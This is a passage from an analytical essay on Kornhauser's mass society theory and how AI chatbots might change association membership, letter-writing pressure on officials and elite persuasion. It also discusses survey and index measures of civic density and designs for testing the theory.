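Kornhauser distinguished private life from membership of intermediate groups, so a person can become lonelier without leaving a union. Fréget and colleagues planned to measure meals, meetings with friends and relatives, and whether people had someone to rely on. These belong to private life, and the list of outcomes includes nothing about unions, churches or clubs. One item on Guingrich and Graziano's scale, "I feel I belong in my community", comes closer, but it measures a feeling rather than membership.

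A French survey found more loneliness, but also more social ties, among people who used AI for companionship. *L'IA émotionnelle, un ami qui vous veut du bien ?* (Hoibian, 2026) reported on 3,000 people questioned in January 2026. About 40 per cent of those who used AI as a friend, lover or source of emotional support said they were always or often lonely, compared with 18 per cent of everyone else. Yet they were more likely than average to see family and friends regularly in person, and more likely to feel part of several communities, such as those based on work, religion, leisure or a cause.

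These people were disproportionately under 40, living in greater Paris and working in managerial or professional jobs, which may explain their busier social lives. The survey also cannot show what they were like before they used a chatbot. Still, it gives reason to doubt that people who confide in AI have nobody else, or that more loneliness means more availability in Kornhauser's sense, since a lonely chatbot user might still belong to a sports club or a choir.

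People may also leave a group too slowly for a month-long experiment to detect. A member who has lost interest may pay her subscription until the end of the year, and the branch may keep her on its membership list for longer.

### Doing without the group, or running it more cheaply

AI could draw members away from associations without making anyone lonelier, by doing some of what people joined them for. A tenant with a leaking roof might once have gone to the tenants' association and learned there that forty neighbours had the same landlord and the same problem. Now he can have a chatbot write a letter about it within a minute. He may get his roof mended sooner, but he won't meet the neighbours there.

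mySociety, a British charity that runs websites for dealing with public bodies, makes a similar argument in *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026). It points out that a chatbot may even suggest the complaint, and warns that the present wave of chatbots encourages "atomised approaches, rather than collective ones". Its own site for freedom of information requests shows an alternative, because it publishes each answer for everybody to use.

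Many unions offer advice about contracts and dismissals as part of the separate reward that Mancur Olson recommended for overcoming the free-rider problem. If a chatbot gives passable advice for free, workers have one less reason to join. A union can still send someone to a disciplinary hearing and call a strike, so members are unlikely to leave just because a chatbot can advise them.

Some official figures are consistent with more people acting alone. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites research that found a sharp rise since 2022 in cases that people brought to American federal courts without lawyers. But many of these people would previously have given up, and AI may have substituted for a lawyer they couldn't afford rather than for an association they would have joined.

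AI may also help small associations survive. Many depend on two or three volunteers to do the paperwork and close when those volunteers move away or get tired. Schmitz and colleagues list tasks AI can take over when someone deals with a government, including explaining rules in plain language, filling in forms, gathering documents and tracking deadlines. A club secretary applying for a grant or a licence has to do all of this. Easier administration would help most where people want to meet but nobody is willing to do the paperwork.

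In 2026, a go-kart track in Sydney was at risk of losing its lease because of competing demands on the car park it used, and its operators appealed for support on social media. *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026) reports that their followers, aided by AI, sent the council 3,682 submissions. The previous record for a development application was 800. AI helped a loose community defend a place where its members meet, but the case does not show whether they became more active as a group, because each could have sent a submission from home without speaking to another supporter.

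Some of the tedious work is also useful in itself. If Zeynep Tufekci is right that the organisers of the March on Washington learned to trust one another while arranging buses and sandwiches, a club that hands such jobs to AI could lose a way for its members to build trust. Easier administration would also help any association, including one that admits only supporters of an extremist party. The rival view of associations implies that this could be dangerous where government is bad.

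The experiments support a modest effect of personal chatbot use on private social life. They are much weaker evidence for raising a country's availability score, which could even fall because AI may help small groups.

### Letters nobody needed to write

AI can change accessibility, the other variable in Kornhauser's model, by making it easy to put pressure on officials between elections. Writing to a legislator used to take an evening and some confidence with words, so an official who received 300 different letters could infer that at least 300 people cared enough to write them.

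Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators could still rely on this in *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023). In 2020 they sent more than 32,000 emails to about 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and the rest by GPT-3, an early language model. On three of the six policy issues, there was no clear difference in reply rates. On the other three, legislators replied to the AI's emails less often, by about four percentage points on average. The replies don't show that the emails changed any votes, but legislators evidently treated many of the AI's emails as letters from constituents.

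Public bodies now receive a lot of AI-assisted mail. A senior caseworker for one British MP estimated that about half of the office's mail involved AI to some degree, according to a Guardian report summarised by 凤凰网科技 (2026) in *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构*. The GMB union, which represents MPs' staff, said that caseloads in some offices had at least doubled. The British information regulator has found that AI is making freedom of information requests more numerous and complex, and that some of them misquote the law (*New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests*, 2026).

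Schmitz and colleagues looked for surges of this kind in 2,288 candidate services across 12 countries. They kept 84 cases, from 11 of the countries, in which an official or a reputable outside source had linked a surge to AI. In almost all of these cases, AI wrote the text and a person did the rest. They do not claim to have measured AI's effect, and only some of the surges began around the time ChatGPT appeared.

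Most of these cases do not show elites becoming more exposed in Kornhauser's sense. About three-quarters concern courts and public services, where people usually want something for themselves, such as a benefit or a tax refund. A man who appeals against a parking fine adds to a council's work but does not press it to change its policy. The rest include freedom of information requests in Australia. They also include public consultations on local plans in Britain and energy strategy in Japan, which are closer to political pressure.

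The clearest example of political pressure comes from Southern California, where the regional air quality board voted seven to five in June 2025 to reject rules that would have discouraged the sale of gas heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules through CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments, and people inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, according to a Los Angeles Times report republished by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

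The headline overstates the evidence. Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive later denied using AI in this campaign. The board had other reasons to hesitate. Nearly 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, by the campaign organiser's count, and a federal prosecutor had threatened legal action. The case shows that mass email can worry a regulator, but it does not show how much of the pressure came from AI or whether it changed the result.

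### Who can vouch for the writers

The air district tried to check whether the comments were genuine by contacting 172 people whose names appeared on them. Of the five who replied, two said they had written their comments and three knew nothing about them. The agency could conclude very little from this and had no quick way to check the other 20,000 comments.

An established group can make such checks easier. A union secretary who brings a minister the views of 500 members can say who they are and when they voted. If half the names turn out to be invented, she will find it harder to get another meeting, whereas a consultant running a single campaign has less to lose. Groups could therefore filter AI-written pressure much as Kornhauser thought they filtered ordinary public pressure. The minister in Pellam can ring the union to check, but his counterpart in Marland, the imaginary mass society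 where most unions have collapsed, has only the messages in his inbox to go on.

But a group can only confirm that its members exist and agreed to the letter, not that they formed their opinion without a chatbot. An industry can also organise local groups as well as emails. Relying on groups also shuts out the second voter, who belongs to none. If officials stop reading letters from people like him, those people may be more drawn to a movement that promises to make officials listen.

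Scully and Henderson, who work for the advocacy organisation RadicalxChange, propose a filter that does not require membership. Software would sort letters by the opinions they express and look for positions shared by people who otherwise disagree. Ten thousand identical letters would count as one view. The filter resembles Kornhauser's case for cross-cutting membership because it gives weight to agreement across the usual divisions. To cheat, a campaign would need to invent supporters who seemed to disagree about everything else. AI can write letters from such people quite easily, so the method still depends on checking that the writers are real.

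Officials may also protect themselves by making it harder to contact them. Some British bodies have begun to limit the length of complaints or to accept them only on fixed forms. Schmitz and colleagues think that fees, limits and requirements to appear in person would stop most surges, and that governments can introduce these measures faster than they can hire staff. The burden falls on people who cannot pay or take a day off work.

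AI could therefore make elites more accessible at first and less accessible later. As mySociety notes, the number of letters becomes a worse guide to how strongly people feel as more of them use AI, so an experienced politician has good reason to ignore the number. Suppose Marland's accessibility falls from 0.9 to 0.6 as ministers stop responding to petitions and mail, while its availability stays at 0.8. Under Kornhauser's formulas, its score for extremist mobilisation then falls from 0.72 to 0.48, and its score for steering by rulers rises from 0.08 to 0.32. Elections would limit the change, because voters could still remove a minister who had stopped reading their letters.

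### What an elite would do with cheaper persuasion

The last change to consider is in what leaders do to the public. *Polarization by Design* gives one account, using a mathematical model of an elite that pays to shift opinion. There are two possible policies, such as keeping or ending a subsidy for textile mills, and in each period chance determines which one the elite prefers. The elite then decides how much to raise or lower the share of the public that supports the subsidy, and it gets its way if at least half the public is on its side.

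Let *p* be the share that supports the subsidy now and *p*′ the share after the elite has done its persuading. The elite chooses *p*′ to make this sum as large as possible:

- *H* × (1 if it gets its preferred policy, 0 if not) − *c*(*p*′ − *p*) + *β* × (the expected value of starting the next period at *p*′)

Here *H* is what getting its way is worth to the elite, *c* is the cost of persuasion, and *β* is how much the elite values the next period relative to this one. The cost rises faster than the size of the shift in opinion, so a 20-point shift costs more than twice as much as a 10-point shift.

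As an example with invented numbers, suppose the government values getting its way at 9 a year, and moving opinion by *x* points costs it *x*²/100. It looks one year ahead and cares equally about both years (*β* = 1). The government and 90 per cent of the public support the subsidy. But the government sees an even chance that it will want to end the subsidy next year, which would require bringing support down to 50 per cent. AI then cuts the cost of persuasion to a quarter of that level. The table shows each plan's average cost to the government, including the value of any policy it fails to get.

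| Plan | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leave opinion alone, and give up if it changes its mind | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Leave opinion alone, and move it 40 points next year if necessary | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Cut support to 77 per cent now, and move it another 27 points if necessary | 5.3 | 1.3 |

AI changes the government's cheapest plan from leaving the consensus alone to starting to weaken public support for a policy it wants now, in case it wants something else next year. The model therefore predicts that a single elite will push opinion towards an even split, and will do so faster as persuasion gets cheaper.

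A second elite changes the government's calculation, because public opinion that is easy for this government to move is also easy for the next one to move. At the old price, a rival that looked only one year ahead would not pay to overturn a majority of more than 80 per cent. A government that feared losing office might therefore push support for the subsidy above 80 per cent, which increases agreement among the public. These positions are the model's "semi-lock" regions. At the AI price in this example, the rival could afford to overturn any majority, so the government could only raise the rival's cost. In the full model, cheaper persuasion can increase or reduce polarisation when two elites alternate, depending on which incentive is stronger.

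The model contains no associations and represents the public as a single number, which stays where the elite leaves it until somebody pays to move it again. The assumption that opinion stays put is doubtful even without associations, since in the largest of the British experiments more than half of GPT-4o's effect on opinion had disappeared after a month. If support for the subsidy drifted back to 90 per cent by next year, the government would have wasted the money it spent on lowering it.

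Adding independent groups that correct what their members hear would make people harder to persuade, and their opinions would return faster to what they were before. Both effects would give the government less reason to divide the public in advance, as Kornhauser's theory would suggest. Groups that the government had captured would have the opposite effect, because persuading a few of their officials could move thousands of members.

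Segmented associations create a different problem. Suppose 46 per cent of the public belong to groups that firmly support the subsidy, 46 per cent belong to groups that firmly oppose it, and 8 per cent belong to no group. The public is already close to the even split that suits a single elite, and the government can change the majority by persuading about half of the unattached 8 per cent. Yet the country would look very well protected if judged by membership alone, because 92 per cent of its people belong to a group.

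## Measuring civic density

A country is protected in the way Kornhauser described only if its groups are independent of the state and have active members who differ in politics, class or religion, so a large number of members alone does not show that it is protected.

Suppose a town has a union run by the governing party, a wildlife charity with 900 donors who never meet, a choir whose members all vote the same way, and an allotment society with 40 active members drawn from every party. A researcher would count four organisations and well over a thousand members, but only the allotment society meets all of Kornhauser's requirements. No single existing source would identify it, so a researcher has to combine several and know what each one leaves out.

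### What surveys ask about membership

The World Values Survey and the European Values Study ask people whether they belong to organisations such as churches, sports clubs, unions, parties and charities. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* combines their latest completed rounds and covers more of the world than any other source on membership, with 156,658 respondents in 92 countries and territories.

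The membership question changes between survey rounds. Sealey, Marrese and Handy (2026) explain in *Who Participates Where?* that some rounds record whether people are active or inactive members, while others record whether they belong to an organisation and whether they do unpaid work for it. A man who plays for his village football club every Saturday is an active member under the first version. Under the second, he looks inactive unless he also volunteers for the club. A country could therefore appear to lose active members between two rounds when only the question had changed. In the latest rounds, the European study recorded whether people belonged and the world survey recorded whether they were active, so a comparison that uses both can only measure membership of any kind.

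This matters because many members are inactive. In the 2017 American survey, 488 of the 2,596 respondents were active members of a charitable organisation and 388 were inactive members, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of survey data. Inactive members therefore made up 44 per cent of the members in the sample, though these counts are not adjusted to match the population.

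The survey method also varies. Interviewers visited people at home in most countries, but people in Japan, Australia and New Zealand answered by post, and people in Canada answered online. People who fill in a long postal questionnaire may be unusually willing to join organizations.

Neither survey measures who controls an organisation. The world survey's 2018 questionnaire in China included a question about union membership, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023). China's only legal unions belong to a national federation controlled by the Communist Party, but the survey counts their members the same way as members of independent unions elsewhere.

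The European Social Survey covers about 30 countries and last completed a round in 2023–24. Its first round, in 2002, had the best questions of the three surveys. It asked whether people were members of each of twelve kinds of organisation, took part, gave money, did voluntary work and had personal friends there. Later rounds have asked mainly about union membership and about work for an organisation in the past year, so the fuller data are now 24 years old. The finding that association members vote populist slightly less often is based on the question about work for an organisation.

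### Why so few people joined in post-communist Europe

Howard's *Postcommunist Civil Society in Comparative Perspective* compares 31 democratic and democratising countries using the World Values Survey of 1995–97. It counts how many of nine kinds of organisation each person belonged to, actively or not. The average was 2.39 in older democracies such as Sweden, Japan and the United States. It was 1.82 in countries that had emerged from non-communist authoritarian rule, such as Spain, Chile and South Korea, and 0.91 in post-communist countries. Within the post-communist group, the average was 1.09 in central and eastern Europe and 0.61 in the former Soviet Union.

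Post-communist countries lagged in membership of every kind of organisation except unions, perhaps because many workers had stayed in the unions they joined under communism. Union membership alone may therefore be a misleading measure of civic life.

Howard's main explanation is that communist governments had made people join state-run organisations, and the experience put them off. An East German secretary told him that after 1989 she had decided she was "not joining anything ever again". Many people were also disappointed by what followed communism.

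His other explanation is that people already had the company they wanted. Under communism they spoke openly only to trusted friends and relatives, and relied on connections to get a car repaired or find goods the shops didn't stock. These private circles remained strong. Someone with six close friends and no memberships is available for mobilisation on Kornhauser's definition, since her friends cannot negotiate with an employer or a minister. But they may well tell her that a chatbot's claim is nonsense, so low membership figures could exaggerate how exposed people like her are to persuasion.

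Newer figures suggest that civic density rose in Poland and fell in Russia. *The weakness of postcommunist civil society reassessed* (Foa and Ekiert, 2017) reports the percentage of people active in each of eight kinds of organisation, averaged across the eight. Multiplying this average by eight gives the number of active memberships per 100 people. In Poland this went from 36 in 2005–08 to 42 in 2010–14, and in Russia from 19 to 11. These figures are not comparable with Howard's, which include inactive members.

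Romania's figures show how unreliable a single survey can be. The country had 46 active memberships per 100 people in the late 1990s, 16 in 2005–08 and 31 in 2010–14. Its associations are unlikely to have lost two-thirds of their active members in a decade and then regained half of them in about five years. Differences between the samples probably explain some of the change, so small gaps between countries deserve little weight.

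Foa and Ekiert think surveys make post-communist civil society look weaker than it is. The number of registered non-governmental organisations in Poland grew by 400 per cent between 1989 and 1994, and thousands more registered each year afterwards, while the membership reported in surveys stayed flat. They argue that such organisations can influence policy and defend people's interests without enrolling many members.

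Kornhauser's idea of availability concerns the ties of ordinary people. Having five times as many organisations in Poland would not make a shop assistant there harder to mobilise if she belonged to none of them.

### Organisations without local members

Political scientist Theda Skocpol described in *Diminished Democracy* (2003) how a country can gain organisations and lose active members at the same time. From the nineteenth century until the 1960s, many of the largest American associations were federations whose local branches sent delegates to state and national meetings. They included fraternal lodges, veterans' associations, farmers' groups and parent-teacher associations. Members elected officers, paid dues and ran their own meetings, and someone who began as a branch treasurer could rise to national office.

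From the 1960s, professionally run advocacy groups took over much of this work. These groups typically have a Washington office, a staff of lawyers and researchers, and money from foundations or mailing-list donors. They may fight for their supporters more expertly than a lodge could. But the supporters seldom meet, and if they dislike a group's policy they can do little except stop giving.

The difference between a federation with local branches and a mailing list matters a great deal for Kornhauser's theory. A branch of a veterans' federation gives its members other people to check a claim with, and a route from the branch meeting to the national government. Skocpol's best-known example is the American Legion, which helped draft and win the GI Bill of 1944, the law that paid for veterans' education. A mailing list gives its members no such meeting place and is close to what Kornhauser called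 a mass organisation.

Skocpol stresses that many of the old federations brought different classes together, but most separated men from women and white people from black people. So a researcher would have to record each organisation's mix of class, race and politics separately.

A register of organisations misses her distinction, because a new advocacy group with five staff and a new federation with 500 branches could each add one to the national total. Questions about active membership capture it better, although a donor who signs every petition may still call herself active.

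### Unions and parties

Union membership has the best long-run figures. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports figures from its database in *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*. *Union density*, the share of employees who belong to a union, fell from 30 per cent across the OECD in 1985 to 15 per cent in 2023/24. It ranges from 4.7 per cent in Colombia to 90 per cent in Iceland.

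Some of this variation has little to do with civic life. In Denmark, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, and partly in Belgium, organisations linked to unions administer unemployment benefit, so a Danish electrician may join mainly for the insurance and never attend a meeting. An average can also hide low membership among the people a campaign targets. About 41 per cent of public employees in the OECD belonged to a union in 2024, but only 10 per cent of private employees did. A campaign that used a chatbot to exploit the closure of textile mills would mostly reach private employees.

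Union density figures go back decades, so they can show decline, which Kornhauser thought especially dangerous. JILPT's *Trade union density rates* (2026), a table from a Japanese labour research institute, lists Germany at 14.1 per cent in 2024 and the United States at 9.9. The lower American rate makes American workers look more exposed. But density had fallen by 7.9 percentage points in Germany since 2000 and by 3.5 in the United States, so German workers look more exposed when measured by recent decline. Both rankings are approximate, because JILPT warns that differences in definitions and methods rule out strict comparison between countries or over time.

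Party membership is harder to interpret. An older comparison by the German Marshall Fund, an American foundation, put average membership at 3 per cent of the electorate in central and eastern Europe and 5.6 per cent in western and southern Europe. *Party Membership in Contemporary Europe*, edited by Hefele and Muzergues (2026), still puts the usual level in central and eastern Europe at 1 to 3 per cent of the population. The German Marshall Fund's *Boosting Party Engagement in Central and Eastern Europe* attributes Poland's very low figure partly to bad memories of communism and partly to leaders who prefer small parties.

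A high membership figure can be a worse sign than a low one. Hefele and Muzergues's book describes western Balkan countries where people join a party to get jobs and services. Someone who got a council job through party membership has a good reason to attend the party's rallies and repeat its account of events. Membership makes that person easier for those in power to mobilise, which is the opposite of what Kornhauser predicted.

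Parties have also changed what they mean by a member. Some offer a "light" digital membership, and others, such as Emmanuel Macron's En Marche, began as personal movements that hardly needed traditional members. A party that signs up 400,000 people through a web form may have fewer active branches than one with 40,000 dues-paying members.

### What the experts rate

Varieties of Democracy, the project that asks experts to score political systems, offers the widest coverage of independence. Bernhard, Tzelgov and colleagues (2015), in *The Varieties of Democracy Core Civil Society Index*, explain how its main index of civil society works. Experts answer three questions about each country in each year:

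- How far does the state control which organisations can form and operate?
- How severely does it repress them?
- How do people take part in them?

About five experts answer each question for a typical country. A statistical model adjusts for differences in how harshly experts mark, and gives less weight to experts whose answers seem less reliable. Experts who rate more than one country help put the scores on a common scale. A second model combines the scores for the three questions.

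A paper for T20 Argentina (2018), a network of think tanks advising the G20 governments, lists the possible answers to the question on participation. In the lowest, the state sponsors most associations, and many people may be active in them, though not entirely by choice. In the second, voluntary organisations exist but few people are active in them. In the third, there are many diverse organisations but little popular involvement. In the highest, there are many organisations and people are at least occasionally active in them.

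This order suits Kornhauser's theory because it ranks a compulsory youth league with a million members below a handful of small voluntary clubs. But it also means the scale does not simply measure how active people are. If a dictatorship fell and everyone left its official associations, the score could rise while activity collapsed. The top answer also does not distinguish a country where a fifth of adults are active from one where three-fifths are, and comparing democracies would require that distinction.

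The combined index can mislead more seriously. Bernhard and colleagues report that Venezuela's answer on participation stayed the same from 1959 to 2012, with many diverse organisations but minimal involvement. The index nevertheless fell sharply under Hugo Chávez, because his government tightened its control of organisations and repressed some of them. Anyone using the index to measure civic density would conclude that Venezuelans had left their groups.

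Asutay and colleagues analysed six of the project's ratings and found two clusters, one about freedom and the other about the breadth and composition of participation. That supports using the two separately. It also helps to explain a disagreement about eastern Europe. Bernhard and colleagues found no evidence that post-communist civil society was less robust than elsewhere between 1989 and 2012, which appears to contradict Howard. But a country scores higher on their index if its government leaves associations alone, while Howard counted how many people had joined them. Both could be right about a country where people are free to form associations but few join them.

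The project's definition is also narrower than Kornhauser's in some ways. It treats parties as separate from civil society, and it includes religious bodies only when they engage in civic or political activity. A congregation that meets only to worship would not count, though its members may well discuss a campaign's messages after the service.

### American counties and Facebook friends

The economists Anil Rupasingha, Stephan Goetz and David Freshwater created the index of social capital used in the two studies of Trump's vote. Its count of associations includes churches, civic groups, unions, professional and political bodies, and sports clubs, but also bowling alleys, gyms and golf courses. The count comes from a government census of workplaces with paid staff, so it leaves out groups run entirely by volunteers, as some tenants' associations are. The index covers more than 3,000 counties,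 but the latest widely used version is for 2014 and does not measure attendance.

Raj Chetty, Matthew Jackson and colleagues took a different approach in *Social Capital I* (2022). They analysed 21 billion friendships among 72 million American Facebook users aged 25 to 44, and measured three things that other indices often mix together:

- *Civic engagement* is the share of users in groups concerned with volunteering or activism, and the number of civic organisations with Facebook pages.
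- *Cohesiveness* is mainly how far a person's friends are also friends with one another.
- *Economic connectedness* is how many better-off friends people on lower incomes have.

A mining village where everyone knows everyone may have very high cohesiveness but very few ties across class. Kornhauser thought such communities were cut off from society, while his opponents thought they were well organised. An index that averaged the two measures would hide this combination. Chetty and colleagues also found that only ties across class strongly predicted whether poor children in an area went on to earn more, so the distinction also matters in practice outside politics.

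Their companion paper, *Social Capital II*, compares the settings in which people make friends. People on lower incomes were more likely to befriend the better-off people they met in religious groups than those they met in their neighbourhoods. This comes closer to measuring cross-cutting membership than anything in the international surveys, because it shows who mixes with whom inside a group. But it covers class rather than politics, and the rich and poor members of a congregation may all vote the same way. Researchers have since produced similar figures for the United Kingdom, though most countries have none.

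| Source | What it counts | Coverage and latest data | What it captures | Chief flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | Active and inactive memberships by type | 66 countries and territories, 2017–23 | Active members | Does not ask who controls the group |
| European Values Study | Memberships by type | 36 countries, 2017–21 | Membership | Latest round does not separate active members by type |
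| European Social Survey | Union membership and work for associations | About 30 countries, 2023–24 | Active people | Full list of associations only in 2002 |
| OECD union density | Share of employees in unions | 38 countries, mostly 2023/24 | Membership of one type of group | Some people join for insurance |
| Party membership | Members as a share of voters or population | Mainly Europe, dates vary | Membership of one type of group | Parties define members differently, and some trade jobs for loyalty |
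| Varieties of Democracy | Experts' ratings of freedom and participation | Most countries, updated yearly | Independence, and activity roughly | Combined index can fall when only freedom changes |
| American county index | Associations, non-profits, turnout and census returns | Over 3,000 counties, 2014 | Existence of groups | Misses groups without paid staff |
| Facebook measures | Civic groups, cohesiveness and ties across class | United States, 2022, with similar British data | Existence, activity online and class mixing | No measure of political mixing |

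### Five countries, two orders

The choice between these sources can reverse a ranking. The table below uses Foa and Ekiert's figures for active membership, again multiplied by eight. The party figures come from *Going, Going, … Gone?* (2012), by Ingrid van Biezen, Peter Mair and Thomas Poguntke, except for Russia's, which counts only the roughly two million members of the governing party, United Russia.

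| Country | Active memberships per 100 people, 2005–08 | Active memberships per 100 people, 2010–14 | Party members per 100 voters, about 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | 67 | 58 | 6.3 |
| Poland | 36 | 42 | 1.0 |
| Russia | 19 | 11 | About 2 |
| Romania | 16 | 31 | 3.7 |
| Bulgaria | 11 | No figure | 5.6 |

Slovenia ranks first by both party membership and active memberships in 2005–08, but the two measures rank the other four countries in exactly opposite orders. Under Kornhauser's theory, AI persuasion would therefore do more damage in Poland than in Bulgaria if we judge by party membership, and less if we judge by active memberships. The survey ranking of active memberships is not stable either, since Romania overtook Russia within a few years.

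Russia is also the clearest case of low membership and strong informal ties. Howard did much of his research there and found people who had no interest in organisations but were deeply involved with their friends and families. Kornhauser's theory still treats them as available for mobilisation, but a count of memberships doesn't measure how much those friends would help them resist persuasion.

The experts' ratings of Russia again differ from the survey results. Their index peaked in the 1990s and fell after 2000, as Vladimir Putin's government tightened its control and groups became less free. Russians did not leave their groups over the same period, and surveyed activity barely changed, from 18 active memberships per 100 people in the late 1990s to 19 in 2005–08.

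Membership counts can mislead when the state runs the organisations, as in China. The Chinese Communist Party had about 76 million members in 2008, or roughly 7 in every 100 adults, which would put China above Slovenia in the party column. The official union federation has reported about 300 million members, around two in five people in work, while only one in ten American employees belongs to a union. Either count would make China look much better protected than Kornhauser's theory implies, because the government can use both organisations to reach people and neither can bargain against it.

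### A small set of measures

Measuring civic density requires several indicators, reported separately because averaging them would hide the differences. Active memberships per person, groups' independence from the state and political mixing within groups would cover most of what the theory needs. Researchers should measure the accessibility of elites separately, because it is a different variable in Kornhauser's model.

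The World Values Survey is the best source for active memberships, if researchers use only rounds with the same question. They should also report how many people have no active membership. Suppose two countries each have 40 active memberships per 100 people. In the first, 40 people have one each, and in the second, 10 people have four each. The first has 60 unattached people and the second has 90, so Kornhauser's theory would predict very different levels of vulnerability. The second also has more of the "joiners" whom the Nazis sought out, which matters for the rival view.

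The Varieties of Democracy ratings of state control and repression measure organisations' independence well enough to separate Slovenia from China. They cover a country's organisations as a whole, so a researcher counting active members would still have to exclude particular memberships, such as those in China's official unions. The ratings are less useful for groups that depend on a party or a rich patron, such as Nepal's party-linked student unions.

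There is no good cross-national measure of political mixing. Existing surveys can show that a country's sports clubs have members from every party, but not whether those members belong to the same clubs. A similar survey in Weimar Germany would have shown that socialists, Catholics and middle-class Protestants all belonged to birdwatching clubs, but not that their clubs were separate. Researchers could get a better measure by asking members how many of the people they regularly see at a group support a different party. Some members would guess wrongly, but a rough answer would be better than none. The answers would also help distinguish between the two theories, since segmentation into separate clubs is part of Berman's explanation for what went wrong in Weimar.

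Existing measures capture only part of accessibility. The useful facts are whether elections are competitive, whether anyone can vote in a party's primary, and whether citizens can force a referendum or remove an official before the next election. A general democracy index is too broad to use. A researcher also should not count how often ministers consult unions and churches, since that describes the influence of groups and would mix the two variables again. Marland, the imaginary mass society where a petition can bring down a minister, would then score higher on accessibility than Pellam, the imaginary pluralist one, even though their elections are equally free.

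## How the prediction could be tested

Suppose an extremist party starts using chatbots in two regions. Its vote rises from 12 per cent to 14 in the region with few associations, and from 6 per cent to 10 in the region with many. The party gained 2 points more where associations were dense, as the rival view predicts. But anyone who compared civic life with votes only after the campaign would think Kornhauser was right, because the party is still stronger where associations are few.

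A test therefore has to separate the level of harm from the amount that AI adds to it. The simplest model that does this is:

- harm = *a* + *b*₁(AI exposure) + *b*₂(civic density) + *b*₃(AI exposure × civic density) + controls

Harm here means extremist mobilisation. The term *b*₂ is the difference civic density makes to harm where there is no AI persuasion. An extra unit of AI exposure adds *b*₁ + *b*₃ × density, so associations weaken AI's effect if *b*₃ is negative and strengthen it if *b*₃ is positive. If the thin region has density 0 and the dense one density 1, the example gives *b*₁ = 2, *b*₂ = −6 and *b*₃ = +2. A simple correlation between thin civic life and extremism mostly reflects *b*₂, so it would look much the same without AI persuasion.

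Each theory's formula gives a value for *b*₃ in this model. If availability is 1 − *D*, Kornhauser's formula gives −*C*, which is −0.9 in a country with very open elites. Berman's gives *S* × (1 − *Q*), which is 0.64 where associations are segmented and government is bad. The table shows the sign each theory predicts in countries with open elites.

| Government and associations | Kornhauser's *b*₃ | Rival view's *b*₃ |
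|---|---|---|
| Good government | Below zero | About zero |
| Bad government, mixed associations | Below zero | About zero, or above it if open clubs also spread extremism |
| Bad government, segmented associations | Below zero, but less so | Above zero |

A *b*₃ of zero or more in well-governed countries with open elites would count against Kornhauser. A *b*₃ of zero or less in badly governed countries with segmented associations would count against the rival view. Researchers need to estimate *b*₃ separately for each kind of country, because an overall average could be zero even if each theory were right about half of the countries. The estimates also need to be precise, because an estimate of −0.1 with a margin of error of 0.6 would fit both theories.

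Whether AI appears to affect isolated people more than members of associations can depend on how researchers measure the effect. Suppose AI raises attendance at a rally from 4 per cent to 6 per cent among isolated people, and from 1 per cent to 2 per cent among members. The increase is larger among isolated people in percentage points, but attendance doubles among members and rises by only half among isolated people. Percentage points suit this question better because the damage depends on how many extra people attend, but researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

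### Comparing countries

The obvious way to estimate *b*₃ is to compare countries, but those with dense associations often differ from others in wealth, trust and the quality of their news. Any of these might limit what AI persuasion can do. Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst (2020), in *Resilience to Online Disinformation*, provide a useful list of such conditions. They wanted to explain why false stories spread more easily in some countries than in others, and identified seven conditions that make a country vulnerable:

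- a polarised society
- a lot of populist communication
- low trust in news
- weak public broadcasting
- audiences scattered across many outlets
- a large advertising market
- heavy use of social media for news

Humprecht and colleagues measured the seven conditions, which do not include civic density, in 18 Western democracies. Northern and western European countries and Canada looked the most resilient, southern European countries looked less so, and the United States formed a group of its own. Together the conditions accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in how many people said they had come across completely made-up stories in the past week.

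That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because seven conditions can fit 18 countries quite well by luck. Two of them, polarisation and scattered audiences, pointed in the opposite direction to the framework's prediction. People also won't report seeing a false story if they believe it. When Humprecht and colleagues instead used experts' ratings of disinformation by governments and parties, the conditions accounted for only 40 per cent of the variation. The framework's outcome is closer to exposure than to harm, so the framework is more useful for choosing control variables than for predicting which countries will resist.

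*Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* extends the framework to Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia and adds two conditions, civil society and political control of the media. Civil society did not clearly predict exposure to disinformation. Countries with stronger civil societies had slightly less exposure before adjustment for the other conditions but more after it, and the adjusted result fell just short of statistical significance. Such reversals are common when a study estimates ten terms from 20 countries, especially when, as here, countries with strong civil societies also tend to have freer media. The result corresponds to *b*₂, so it does not show whether associations change the effect of a persuasive message.

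In the same study, Poles trusted the media more than people in the other three countries did, although the governing party had taken over the state broadcaster. Trust in news may therefore not always be protective, so the model should include it alongside a measure of how independent the news is.

*Distributed Discovery of News and Perceived Misinformation Exposure* (Chan, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2023) is the closest existing precedent for estimating *b*₃. It used a survey of 91,061 people in 46 countries to test whether national conditions altered the link between how people found news online and whether they reported seeing false information. Of the five conditions tested, only strong public broadcasting weakened the link as the framework predicts, and it did so only between searching for news and reporting false information about politics. The results for media trust show why *b*₂ and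 *b*₃ need separate estimates. In countries with more trust, fewer people reported seeing false claims about Covid-19, but searching for news was associated with a slightly larger rise in such reports.

Smaller studies disagree about which conditions matter. For *Complicating the Resilience Model*, Boulianne, Tenove and Buffie (2022) surveyed people in the United States, Canada, Britain and France. They found that people who followed news organisations on social media reported seeing more misinformation and shared more of it. Trusting the national news or using a public broadcaster did not protect people. Humprecht, Esser and colleagues compared six countries and found that extreme ideology made people more willing to spread disinformation in some countries, and low education did in others.

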